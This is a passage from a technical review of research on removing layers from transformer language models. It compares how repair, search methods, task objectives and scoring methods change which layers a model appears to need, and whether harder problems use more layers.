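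One map replaces a whole run of layers, so it approximates their joint effect, including the extra damage from removing neighbors together. Separate runs need separate maps, each built as if the rest of the network were intact. In Su and colleagues' comparisons, repair cut the share of the damage due to interactions by between a fifth and a half when the most groups were removed.

Repair also changed the optimum from two or three separate runs of layers to one run, sometimes with a second, shorter one. The best single run was the exact optimum in 9 of 18 cases and within 5 percent of it in 13.

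The best layers to remove therefore depend on whether the model will be repaired. Without repair, the best combination of 12 layers to remove from Llama-3.1-8B gives a perplexity of 84.2. Repairing that model lowers it to 44.1, but choosing the layers with the repair in mind lowers it to 35.1. When eight layers were removed from Gemma-3-4B or Qwen3-14B, repairing the combination that was best without repair made the result slightly worse. Conversely, when Su and colleagues selected layers for removal with repair but left the repair out, perplexity was about four times as high on average.

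Shopkhoev and colleagues reported that removing the run of layers whose input and output are most similar is the best or nearly the best choice. Su and colleagues found that models pruned this way had 11 to 189 percent higher perplexity than the repaired optimum. When they removed 8 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, the model pruned by similarity was among the most accurate on benchmarks, but its perplexity was 79 percent higher than that of the model whose layers they chose with repair.

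Similarity is a poor guide to perplexity because it counts all changes to the stream as equally harmful. Su and colleagues instead measured the error that remains after repair, multiplied it at each token by the gradient of the loss, and added up the squares. This gives more weight to errors in directions that strongly affect the loss. The run with the lowest score was within 5 percent of the best one at 19 of 22 run lengths, compared with 2 of 22 for similarity.

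More repair makes the choice of layers matter less. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, the gap between layers selected by similarity and layers selected with repair had shrunk, and the similarity choice was slightly better in one of eight settings.

### How much better searching helps

*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) treats layers as players in a game whose payoff is the model's performance. It ranks layers by their Shapley value, a layer's average contribution over many different sets of other layers. For the two groups whose deletion does 0.10 and 0.15 damage separately and 0.60 together, the Shapley value splits the extra 0.35 equally, giving 0.275 and 0.325. These values add up to the joint damage, but neither is the damage from deleting that group alone. With more layers, exact Shapley values add up to the damage from deleting all of them, not the damage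 from deleting a smaller set.

Calculating each layer's exact value would require testing every possible set of layers. Ding and colleagues tested 8,000 random sets, each keeping 18 to 30 layers, and trained a small network to predict the result from the list of layers present. They used its predictions to estimate each layer's value. The predictions explained about 94 percent of the variation in results for sets like those in training, but about 25 percent when most of the sets kept only 12 to 16 layers. The interactions between layers therefore seem to change as more layers are deleted.

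The method did better than SLEB when removing 12 layers from Llama-2-7B (a WikiText-2 perplexity of 38.1 compared with 58.1) but worse on Llama-3-8B (304.5 compared with 126.9).

Ding and colleagues also give an example of how testing layers one at a time can mislead. In the model they tested, layers 27 and 10 did the least damage when removed alone, but removing 10 and 11 together did less damage than removing 27 and 10. This is weak evidence, because the perplexities were 15.43 and 15.45, a difference of less than 0.2 percent. It also runs against the general pattern, because the adjacent layers interacted less than the distant ones.

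Jansen, Rausch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization*, predict joint costs without deleting anything. They attach a multiplier to each layer's output, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 if the layer is missing, and measure how fast the loss changes with each multiplier on 2,048 samples of text. If a(i) is this gradient for layer i, the predicted cost of removing a set of layers is the average over samples of

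(sum of a(i) over the removed layers)²

If two layers each have a gradient of 1 on the same sample, the predicted damage is 1 for deleting either layer alone and 4 for deleting both, an interaction of +2. If their gradients are 1 and −1, the predicted damage from deleting both is zero. Because a square is never negative, the formula cannot predict that removing critical layers improves the model.

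Jansen and colleagues removed half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and briefly retrained what remained. Removing layers 2, 16 and 18 to 31 gave better results on several benchmarks than removing the combination with the lowest predicted damage. They conclude that a good choice of layers to remove need not be a single consecutive run. This combination still includes a run of 14 layers, which agrees with the finding that repair favors removing one long run and a few layers elsewhere.

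*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven search methods, including versions of SLEB and of Jansen and colleagues' method, for removing seven or nine layers without repair from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. When every method tried to minimize perplexity on C4 web text, removing the layers that individually raised perplexity the least gave a perplexity, averaged over three collections of text, at most 18 percent above that of the best method. In a comparison on Llama 3 8B that selected layers by their effect on commonsense questions, this simple method took about nine minutes. A search that kept several candidate combinations at each step took almost four hours and gave accuracy about two points higher.

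Kim and colleagues conclude that complex searches add little, but Su and colleagues found that choosing layers by the damage each causes when deleted alone could be several times worse than the optimum. Kim and colleagues did not test a Gemma model, where Su and colleagues found the largest gap, and they compared the methods with one another rather than with the exact optimum. With repair, Su and colleagues found that choosing layers by their individual damage left perplexity 21 percent higher on average than their greedy search did.

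### The layers that matter for MMLU

The objective used to choose which layers to delete can matter far more than the search method. Kim and colleagues chose nine layers to remove from Qwen3 8B by each layer's individual effect on either C4 perplexity or the model's preference for correct answers to commonsense questions. Choosing by perplexity gave an average perplexity of 32, while choosing by answer preference gave more than 54,000. Yet average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks was almost the same, at 54.7 and 53.3 percent respectively, compared with 74.1 percent for the intact model and 37.5 percent for guessing. Kim and colleagues changed both the measure and the texts and used a single random seed, so it is unclear which change caused the difference in perplexity.

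Su and colleagues found a sharper conflict on MMLU. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, the middle layers that matter least for WikiText perplexity are the ones MMLU answers depend on. Choosing which layers to delete so that WikiText predictions are preserved removes these middle layers, and MMLU accuracy falls to about 25 percent, the level of guessing. Choosing by block influence removes mostly deep layers and keeps much more accuracy when a moderate number of layers are removed. Su and colleagues also ran their search with 285 MMLU validation questions as the objective. They repaired all the models in the table with the same linear method, fitted on WikiText.

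| Model (intact MMLU accuracy) | Layers removed | Chosen for WikiText | Chosen by block influence | Chosen for MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (68.4) | 8 of 32 | 27.0 | 67.1 | 67.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (68.4) | 12 of 32 | 24.0 | 58.4 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-14B (80.8) | 10 of 40 | 24.7 | 68.4 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B (80.8) | 15 of 40 | 24.0 | 24.6 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B (60.6) | 8 of 34 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 53.0 |

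The models that kept their MMLU accuracy predicted ordinary text much worse. Layers chosen for MMLU gave 1.7 to 4.9 times the WikiText perplexity of layers chosen for WikiText. All the models received the same kind of repair, fitted on the same text, so the repair is unlikely to explain the difference in MMLU scores.

The WikiText-selected models had not simply lost the answer format either. With a quarter of the layers removed, they still put 80 to 93 percent of their probability on the letters A to D, and none gave the same answer to more than 56 percent of the questions. In contrast, after the run of layers selected by similarity was removed from Qwen3-14B, the model put only 6 percent of its probability on those letters and answered A to 80 percent of the questions. Both models scored about 25 percent, so the scores alone would not show whether a model had lost the answers or the format.

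The conflict does not always occur. Removing 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers lowered MMLU accuracy from 83.5 percent to 52.4 percent when the layers were chosen for WikiText, and to 24.1 percent when they were chosen by similarity.

### Stating a minimum number of layers

Any claim about how many layers a model needs has to specify the objective, the repair and the search. If Llama-3.1-8B counts as working when its perplexity is at most 27.4, double the intact model's 13.7, then whether 24 of its 32 layers are enough depends on the repair. The best way to remove eight layers in groups of two gives a perplexity of 33.6 without repair, which is over the limit, while the best choice with linear repair gives 22.2, which is within it. Removing ten layers with linear repair gives 28.3, just over the limit.

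The answer changes again if the standard is MMLU accuracy. For the model to keep 90 percent of its original accuracy, 20 layers are enough when MMLU questions guide the choice of layers, but 24 are not enough when WikiText does. Jansen and colleagues removed eight layers from the same model without repair, leaving 24. Their two best methods kept MMLU accuracy at 63 to 65 percent, which would pass, but the share of GSM8K math problems the model solved fell from 70 percent to zero.

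None of these figures is a final minimum, because even Su and colleagues searched only pairs of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has the same WikiText deletion curve in all these cases, so summing that curve cannot give the right number for each.

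## How the layers that matter change with the task and the scoring method

Which layers a model can lose depends on the task and the scoring method. Su and colleagues found that MMLU answers relied on the middle layers that mattered least for WikiText. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the group that developed SLEB) deleted one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the resulting models on MMLU in three ways. Two tests compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, and in the third the model wrote its answer. In the probability tests, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the models wrote their answers, deleting middle and deep layers also lowered accuracy substantially.

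The questions and the deleted layers were the same in all three tests, so the difference comes from the scoring. Song and colleagues attribute it to the multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency that writing requires. But a written test is also stricter in ways unrelated to reasoning.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

In likelihood scoring, the experimenter compares the probabilities of the offered answers and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Suppose a damaged model gives the letter B a probability of 0.05, the letters A, C and D 0.01 each, and the word "The" 0.30. Likelihood scoring records B. If the model instead writes its answer by always taking the most probable token, it starts with "The", and what follows may or may not contain the right answer. To be chosen when Llama 3 writes this way, the right token must be more probable than about 128,000 others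 in the vocabulary, compared with three others in likelihood scoring.

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often a pruned model can still choose the right answer but no longer write it. They removed half of the individual weights of Qwen3-8B rather than whole layers, so their results are evidence about scoring, not depth. They used questions in nine languages that the intact model got right both when it wrote an answer and when it chose among four. The pruned model still chose the right answer but wrote a wrong one for 28 percent of these questions, including 12 percent of those in English and 39 percent of those in Swahili.

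In these cases, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 in the pruned model's predictions, so typically only a few tokens ranked above it. Wen and colleagues also sampled ten answers per question from each model. At least one was right for 56.3 percent of questions with the pruned model and 57.0 percent with the intact one. When the models always took the top token, pruning lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 37.8 percent. The pattern was less consistent in smaller Qwen models, which more often lost the ability to choose the right answer as well.

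Some of the lost answers were correct but less specific. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The test counts the second answer as an error, although 1427 is in the 15th century. A layer whose deletion made answers vaguer would look necessary on a test with written answers but not on a multiple-choice test.

### Long answers look deeper than short ones

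A written answer also gives the model more chances to fail. Suppose that deleting a layer spoils 1 percent of tokens, independently, and that one spoiled token ruins the answer. A one-token answer then stays intact 99 percent of the time, while a 200-token solution stays intact with probability 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. Deleting the layer does the same damage per token in both tasks, but the layer looks almost irrelevant to the short answer and indispensable to the long one.

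Longer answers also exaggerate differences between layers. If deleting layer A spoils 0.1 percent of tokens and deleting layer B spoils 1 percent, a one-token answer stays correct 99.9 and 99 percent of the time, a difference too small for a test of a few hundred questions to detect. A 200-token solution stays correct 82 and 13 percent of the time. The deletion curve would drop sharply at layer B for the long task and be nearly flat for the short one.

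Real errors do less damage than this calculation assumes, because a model can replace a word with a synonym or correct itself later. If only one spoiled token in ten ruins the answer, removing the 1 percent layer leaves 82 percent of the 200-token solutions intact. Errors also come in clusters, so more long answers escape them entirely than if errors were independent. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but it always makes the longer task look more sensitive.

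Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, deleted each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in turn. On GSM8K and MATH500, which test mathematics, deleting the most important layers lowered accuracy by 60 to 80 percent of its original level. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the largest drops were only 10 to 30 percent. They conclude that mathematics depends on specialized layers and factual recall does not.

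A TriviaQA answer is typically a name or a short phrase, while a math solution can run to hundreds of tokens. If deleting a layer caused fatal errors at a constant rate of 0.6 percent per token, about 30 percent of 200-token solutions would still be correct, compared with 98 percent of three-token answers. So a deletion could do equal damage per token in both tasks and still sharply reduce accuracy on mathematics while barely changing it on TriviaQA. Length does not explain why deleting one layer does so much more damage than deleting its neighbors, so the layers with sharp drops must differ from the others, even if they are not specific to mathematics.

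Shrestha and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on arithmetic that needs only a one-token answer. They gave it 200 prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked whether it gave the right digit the highest probability among the ten digits. Accuracy dropped substantially when they deleted layers near the middle of the stack, about the same layers whose deletion hurt accuracy on GSM8K. This is the best evidence that some middle layers of Llama matter for arithmetic itself and not just for writing long answers.

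Long answers can also break down into repetition, so Shrestha and colleagues checked whether this explained the pruned models' failures. Near the layers whose deletion hurt Qwen and Llama most on mathematics and code, the text stayed largely fluent. Deleting layer 24 of Mistral-7B did cause much more repetition, but scores held up because the model gave a valid answer before it began repeating itself. In one fluent solution, a pruned model correctly worked out that 32 chickens lay 6 eggs a day each, but then wrote that 32 × 6 is 364.

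Their results on XSum are harder to interpret. Deletions that ruined performance on math and code mostly didn't affect one-sentence summaries, which they explain by the specialized skills that math and code require. But with a 1 percent error rate per token, a 25-token summary would contain no errors 78 percent of the time, and because summaries are usually scored by overlap with a reference, a wrong word lowers the score only slightly. A fairer control would be a task that requires no arithmetic but has answers as long and as strictly marked as math solutions, such as copying a long passage exactly.

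### Whether reasoning is in the deep layers

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers, while reasoning relies heavily on deeper ones. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. In key-value retrieval, the model must find the value for a given key. MathQA is a multiple-choice test of math problems.

| Task | How the model answers | Largest drop, in points of accuracy | Where deletion does damage |
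|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Chooses an ending | About 30 | Early layers |
| Key-value retrieval | Likelihood scoring | About 80 | First few layers |
| MathQA | Chooses an option | About 6 | Early and middle layers |
| GSM8K | Writes a solution | 60 or more | Early and middle layers |

The score drop differs tenfold between the two math tests, although the model is the same. Scores on the multiple-choice test have less room to fall, and that test does not require a long solution. Neither test shows that mathematics needs Llama's deep layers. On GSM8K, removing early and middle layers did most of the damage, and Song and colleagues write that the deep layers help to stabilize the result. This contradicts their general conclusion and an earlier passage in the same paper, where they group Llama with Qwen as depending on middle and deep layers.

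The evidence that reasoning depends on deep layers comes mostly from Qwen3-8B, which Song and colleagues tested on GSM8K with one and with four worked examples in the prompt. In both settings, deleting layers 6, 23 and 35 caused some of the largest drops, which exceeded 50 points in the worst cases. The model has 36 layers, numbered from 0, so layer 6 is the seventh and layer 35 is the last. Only layer 23, about two thirds of the way up, is therefore evidence that reasoning depends on a deep layer other than the last.

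Removing the last layer gives weak evidence about reasoning, because in some models it also harms performance on ordinary text. Song and colleagues also removed single attention heads from layer 35. Removing some of these heads, which they call "reasoning heads", lowered accuracy by about 60 points, as much as removing the whole layer. But a head in the last layer acts directly on the scores for the next token, so removing it could spoil any written answer. To show that the heads serve reasoning, one would have to remove them while the model writes long answers that need no reasoning, and find that those answers stay intact.

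Song and colleagues found a different pattern when they removed heads from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. The largest drop from removing a single head shrank with depth, from about 3 points at layer 12 to 1.5 at layer 18 and 0.8 at layer 30. This is only weak evidence, because they tested three layers and the drops are small enough that chance may have affected the pattern.

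Nepal and colleagues found the layers that matter most for mathematics at quite different depths in the two models they studied. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was layer 23, about 85 percent of the way up. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was layers 15 and 18, near the middle. These positions stayed the same in the base models, in versions trained to follow instructions, and in versions that had learned to solve problems by imitation or by reinforcement learning. They were also the same for easy and hard problems. (Nepal and colleagues call these layers critical because deleting them lowers accuracy, not because it doubles perplexity.)

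To explore what these layers do, they sorted the tokens of a long math prompt into clusters after every layer and compared them with the clusters after the first layer. The match fell most sharply around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, and these ranges include the layers that mattered most. The match hardly fell on a prompt of trivia questions. They speculate that solving a problem requires relating different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators, and that these layers do this. They call the analysis exploratory because it uses only one prompt per task.

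The layers that matter for mathematics may not be specific to it. After Shrestha and colleagues deleted layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B, the model also made many more mistakes closing parentheses in code. An ability that both tasks require, such as keeping exact track of symbols, would explain this better than a layer dedicated to arithmetic.

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) gives another case in which the middle layers matter most. Falcon-H1 combines attention with state-space components, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at individual tokens. Removing attention from the middle third of its layers lowered GSM8K accuracy from 40 percent to zero. Early layers were important more generally. Removing the state-space components from the early third lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.8 to 25.5 percent, while removing them from the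 late third left it at 53.8 percent.

These results support the claim that mathematics depends heavily on a few layers beyond those every task needs, but not the broader claim that reasoning is deep. The position of those layers varies from about the middle to near the end, depending on the model.

### Small changes to the stream can decide an answer

The studies that removed many deep layers mostly chose the ones that least changed the direction of the residual stream. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, show that this measure is a poor predictor of how much removing a layer hurts accuracy. They prove that for any set of labeled inputs, one can build a transformer that answers every input correctly, but answers none correctly when the layer that changes the stream's direction least is removed.

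A toy network shows how this happens. The stream starts at (100, 0), and the network outputs "yes" if the second coordinate ends up larger than the first. One layer adds 1 to the second coordinate, which gives (100, 1). This changes the stream's direction so little that the layer's block influence is about 0.00005. The next layer adds 200 times the second coordinate to that coordinate, which gives (100, 201), and the output is "yes". Without the first layer, the second adds 200 times zero, so the stream stays at (100, 0) and the output is "no".

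Hinostroza and colleagues deleted single layers from the open models Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, which obviously matter. The correlation between a layer's similarity score and the change in accuracy was moderate in Pythia (−0.46), weak in Mistral (−0.23) and very weak in OLMo (−0.15). Layer 16 of OLMo had a low score, yet deleting it lowered accuracy by 66 percent on average.

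They also report that the similarity score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 percent of cases. That figure makes the score look worse than it is, because random guessing among 28 layers would be wrong 96.4 percent of the time and being off by one place hardly matters. They counted 53.6 percent of the cases as substantial errors.

They propose measuring relevance by accuracy directly:

relevance of a layer = 1 − max(A′ − r, 0) / max(A − r, 0)

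Here A is the intact model's accuracy, A′ is its accuracy without the layer, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. If a model scores 65 percent on a four-option test and 45 percent without some layer, the layer's relevance is 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. A layer has a relevance of 0 if removing it makes no difference, and 1 if removing it reduces the model to guessing. Relevance is negative if accuracy rises without the layer.

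Relevance varied much more between tasks by this measure than by the similarity score. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41 percent on MathInstruct, a set of math problems, but by only about 1 percent on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks.

Gromov and colleagues found that HellaSwag and GSM8K scores fell as soon as any layers were removed, and took this as a sign that reasoning needs the deep layers. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B, but removed layers one at a time according to accuracy on each task's training questions. The model still scored over 75 percent on HellaSwag after losing 22 percent of its layers, compared with about 79 percent when intact. Removing two layers barely lowered GSM8K accuracy. The immediate drop in the earlier study was therefore at least partly due to which layers were removed.

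Hinostroza and colleagues also provide partial evidence that, for MMLU, the text used to choose layers matters more than the measure. They removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers, choosing them by either accuracy or perplexity. When they used MMLU's own training questions, the pruned model scored 63.0 percent on MMLU with accuracy and 59.0 with perplexity, close to the intact model's 65.1. The score was only 29.3 when they measured perplexity on a mix of questions from eight benchmarks, and 28.5 when they measured accuracy on C4 web text. On other tests the measure mattered too. With each test's own training questions, choosing by perplexity gave an average score of 54.9 across the eight benchmarks, compared with 67.5 for accuracy.

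Fine-tuning after the removal again hid most of these differences. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and then fine-tuned the model, even a random choice of layers was competitive, although choosing layers by accuracy still worked better when they removed half.

Choosing a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers by measuring accuracy for every layer took 4.6 hours on average, compared with less than nine minutes for the similarity score. In *Task-aware Block Pruning with Output Distribution Signals for Large Language Models*, Jo, Ko and colleagues (2026) look for a faster signal that still depends on the task. They attach a copy of the model's output step to every layer, much like the logit lens, and compare the predictions before and after each layer on multiple-choice questions.

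Jo and colleagues turn these changes into two scores and remove the layers that score lowest. One score is the share of questions on which the layer moves the prediction in the desired direction, such as toward lower entropy. The other is the average size of the change, regardless of direction. This is a reasonable way to find layers to remove, but like the logit lens, it misses intermediate results that only later layers turn into a prediction. In the toy network above, the layer that adds 1 would score low because the first coordinate is still far ahead after that layer. A low score therefore does not show that the layer is unnecessary for the task.

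### Deletions that raise accuracy

Negative relevance occurs in practice. When Hinostroza and colleagues deleted layer 23 of Mistral, the model's accuracy rose by about 25 percent on MathInstruct and fell by about 6 percent on CodeAlpaca.

*TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025; Findings of ACL 2026) introduced a method based on such gains. Like SLEB, it deletes layers one at a time, but at each step it chooses the layer whose removal gives the highest accuracy on the target task. It stops when accuracy falls more than 8 percent below the intact model's. The largest gains were in mathematics. Deleting a single layer raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 39 to 59 percent on GSM8K-Hard, a selection of GSM8K problems with more than five premises.

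The layers whose deletion improved mathematics scores were early to middle ones, such as layer 3 in Llama and layer 12 in Lucie, a French-English model. Scores on tests of knowledge and common sense improved less, and mostly when later layers were deleted. Deletion helps only if the layers are chosen for the specific task. When Naim and colleagues instead used cosine similarity to choose which two layers of Llama to delete, its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 79.5 to 58.5 percent.

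The best of many deletions can show a gain by luck alone. Suppose that deleting any one layer changes whether the answer is right on a fifth of 500 questions, with as many gains as losses on average. The measured change in accuracy then has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the best of 32 such deletions would appear to raise accuracy by about 4 points even though none of them helps. Naim and colleagues selected layers on 500 to 1,500 questions and report that the choice was stable above 500. A gain of 20 points is far too large to be luck, but gains of one or two points on other tasks call for more caution.

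Some of the gain from deleting layers probably comes from a change in how the model gives its answer rather than in what it can work out. Naim and colleagues mainly had the models write answers in a fixed format. Intact Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.9 percent on MMLU this way, and deleting one layer raised the score to 59.9. That was still below the 68.4 percent that Su and colleagues measured in another test for an intact model of the same name. After Naim and colleagues fine-tuned the intact model on MMLU, it scored 63.6 percent, and deleting two layers then added only 0.6 points, so fine-tuning seems to have corrected most of what deletion had corrected. The way the model gives its answer cannot explain every gain, because deletion also raised scores under likelihood scoring, by about 3 points on ARC-Easy.

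Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, also found that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can do better on some tasks without one layer's attention step. They set the attention step of one layer at a time to zero and left its MLP in place, because removing even one MLP often made the output incoherent. On MMMU, a test with college-level questions in many subjects, 54.1 percent of tasks improved by more than 5 percent when some layer lost its attention step in a model built on Llama 3, as did 75.6 percent in Qwen-VL. They call a layer "task-interfering" if removing its attention step improves a task in this way.

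Those shares overstate the effect because the best layer was chosen and scored on the same questions. On a 30-question task, two more correct answers add 6.7 points. Liu and colleagues therefore also chose the layer using 10, 15 or 20 example questions and tested it on others. Across ten tasks, the Llama-based model gained 2.7 to 5.4 points on average. Qwen-VL gained 1.7 points with 10 examples and 1.4 with 15, but lost 0.3 with 20. They picked these tasks because the models were weak at them, so the averages do not apply to tasks in general.

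Their most striking result, a gain of 16.6 points for Qwen-VL on questions about maps, appeared only with 15 examples. The gain was 2.4 points with 10 examples and zero with 20. All the scores on this task are multiples of 1/42, so the test probably had 42 questions, and a gain of 16.6 points would be seven more correct answers.

Similar tasks respond to deletion in similar ways, which is a more reliable sign that the effect is systematic. For each of nearly 100 tasks, Liu and colleagues measured how removing each layer's attention changed accuracy, then compared the results across tasks. Tasks that involve quantities, such as arithmetic and geometry, had similar results to one another, as did science tasks, and random noise would not produce such groups.

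Liu and colleagues suggest that each layer learns a compromise between all the tasks in its training, which helps on average but can hurt a particular task. This fits the finding that deleting one layer can help mathematics and harm code. But Naim and colleagues trained a small transformer on a single task, learning linear functions from examples in the prompt, and some of its layers still lowered its accuracy, so competition between tasks is not the only reason a layer can hurt performance.

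Individual attention heads can hurt performance too. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports that removing a few heads from SmolLM3, a small open model, raised its accuracy on unseen arithmetic problems from 70.4 to 83.5 percent. Gains on the paper's three other tasks were between 1 and 2.5 points. A layer may therefore contain some parts that help a task and others that hurt it, and deleting the whole layer measures only their net effect.

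### What a gain means for a needed layer

Accuracy also combines gains and losses across questions, so a deletion curve of accuracy can miss a layer's effects. Suppose a layer corrects the answers to 10 questions out of 100 and spoils the answers to 10 others. Deleting it leaves accuracy unchanged, so the layer looks irrelevant even though it decides a fifth of the answers. If it spoils 15 instead, deleting it raises accuracy by 5 points, although the model still needs it for the 10 it corrects. Comparing answers question by question would show these effects.

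When deleting a layer raises the score, it is also harder to state how many layers are enough. Suppose a model scores 39 percent when intact, 59 percent without layer 3, and 45 percent without layers 3 and 20. The task needs neither layer if the standard is the intact model's score, but it needs layer 20 if the standard is the best score that any set of the model's layers achieves. For this reason, Naim and colleagues report two shortened models for each task, the one with the highest accuracy and the shortest one that still matches the intact model.

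The usual notion of needed depth also assumes that a sufficient set of layers stays sufficient when another layer is added. In this example, if a task requires 50 percent accuracy, the model without layer 3 passes and the full model fails, so a search that removes layers until the score first falls below the standard would stop without removing any. In practice, this problem seems to be confined to the first few deletions. Naim and colleagues removed layers until accuracy was 8 percent below the intact model's, and never saw accuracy recover once it had fallen below the intact model's. But they always chose the layer that seemed best to remove at each step, so they might have missed a combination of deletions that did recover accuracy.

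A gain in accuracy from deleting a layer does not show that the intact model uses fewer layers for the task. A middle layer might compute the right answer, and a later one might replace it with a more common but wrong one. Deleting the later layer would then raise accuracy without shortening the computation that produced the right answer. Naim and colleagues found that for many tasks, predictions read from an intermediate layer were more accurate than the final ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

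## Do harder problems use more layers?

A step that needs another step's result has to happen in a later layer, unless the model writes some of the steps out as text. A problem with more of these dependent steps should therefore use more layers. If experiments found that it does, that would be good evidence that skipping layers can measure how much depth a behavior needs.

Csordás and colleagues had some reason to expect that harder problems would use more layers. Among 132 open base models on a public leaderboard, those with more layers scored higher, even after accounting for the width of their vectors and MLPs. But they found no sign of this in the Llama and Qwen models they examined. Later studies partly contradict this finding.

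### How skipping one layer affects the others

Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten random GSM8K problems. If h(l) is the stream entering layer l in the intact model, and h′(l) is the same stream when layer s is skipped, the relative change in what a later layer l adds is

‖(h(l+1) − h(l)) − (h′(l+1) − h′(l))‖ / ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖

A value of 0 means that skipping layer s did not change layer l's contribution, and a value of 1 means that the change was as large as layer l's normal contribution. The values for all pairs of a skipped layer and a later one, 3,160 in an 80-layer model, form a map of which layers depend on which.

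Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the contributions of later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Skipping a late layer still changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. Csordás and colleagues infer that the late layers mostly adjust the prediction of the current token independently of one another.

The contrast was sharper when a layer was skipped only up to a certain position and the effect was measured only at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half then had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. The late layers therefore seem to compute little that the model reuses at later tokens.

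Some of this contrast follows from the architecture. Attention in a given layer reads earlier positions only as they stand at that depth, so whatever layer 70 stores at one token can reach later tokens only through layers 71 to 80. Late layers are therefore bound to have less influence on later predictions. But this alone should make their influence decline gradually with depth, whereas Csordás and colleagues saw a marked difference between the two halves of the model.

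Other measurements changed at about the same depth. Layers' contributions became smaller relative to the stream near the middle. The cosine similarity between the contribution and the stream turned from negative to positive, which suggests that layers went from erasing what was in the stream to strengthening it. From there on, the logit lens's predictions moved quickly toward the model's final predictions.

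Llama 3.1 8B and 405B behaved in the same way, and so did Qwen 3 8B and 14B, though less clearly. Qwen 3 32B was an exception, because its early layers made little use of what other layers had stored at earlier tokens. It began combining information from those tokens only around layer 40 of 64, much of it through a single layer. Its late layers still had little effect on later tokens. The change therefore often happens at the midpoint, but not in every model.

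### The depth score

To compare easy and hard problems, Csordás and colleagues reduced each set of partial-skipping results to one number. If e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens, the depth score is

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

where both sums run over all layers. The effect e(l) can be either the change in later layers' contributions or the change in output probabilities. The depth score is the average position of the layers, weighted by how much each one matters. A few cases for a model with four layers show what it does and does not measure.

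| Effects of layers 1 to 4 | Layers with any effect | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 4 |

Using all four layers gives the same score as using only the first and last, and the highest score comes from a case in which only one layer matters. Doubling every effect also leaves the score unchanged. The score therefore cannot be used to count the layers a problem needs.

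The score can still detect a difference if harder problems use the same early layers as easy ones and then some higher ones. For example, changing the layer effects from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1, 0) raises the score from 1.5 to 2. Csordás and colleagues looked for such a rise in MATH, a dataset that grades its problems by difficulty, and in MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of hops. A hop is one factual lookup, and each lookup after the first needs the previous answer. With 20 random examples for each level, they found that the score stayed flat on both datasets in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and in the three Qwen 3 models.

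This test could easily miss a modest difference. If an easy problem uses the first 40 layers of an 80-layer model equally, its score is 20.5. If a harder problem uses the first 46 layers equally, its score is 23.5, so six extra layers raise the score by only three. With 20 examples per difficulty level, the test would detect this difference only if scores varied little between examples of the same difficulty.

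Another weakness of the MATH result is that harder problems usually have longer written solutions. If each token takes about as much work in a long solution as in a short one, a harder problem needs more tokens but not more layers. MQuAKE is the better test because the model gets no written intermediate steps.

They also examined individual prompts with a method they call residual erasure, which replaces the stream at one token, after one layer, with an average vector that contains no information about the token, and measures how much the answer changes. Repeating this at every layer shows how far up the stack the model still needs the token. If a model did a chain of sums in order, it would need the numbers in later sums up to higher layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers in an arithmetic question mattered until about the middle of the stack, whichever step they belonged to. The result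 for a two-hop question was less clear. Qwen 3 models used the tokens for more layers, but the number of layers was again about the same for every step. These are single prompts, so they are more useful as illustrations of the flat depth scores than as further evidence for them.

### Measures that disagree about the same model

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and 28 to 64 layers. They compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, and with versions that DeepSeek had trained on long chains of thought from its R1 model. Their tests were HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, a set of high-school competition problems. They repeated the skipping experiments, but the numbers they give for effective depth come from three other measures:

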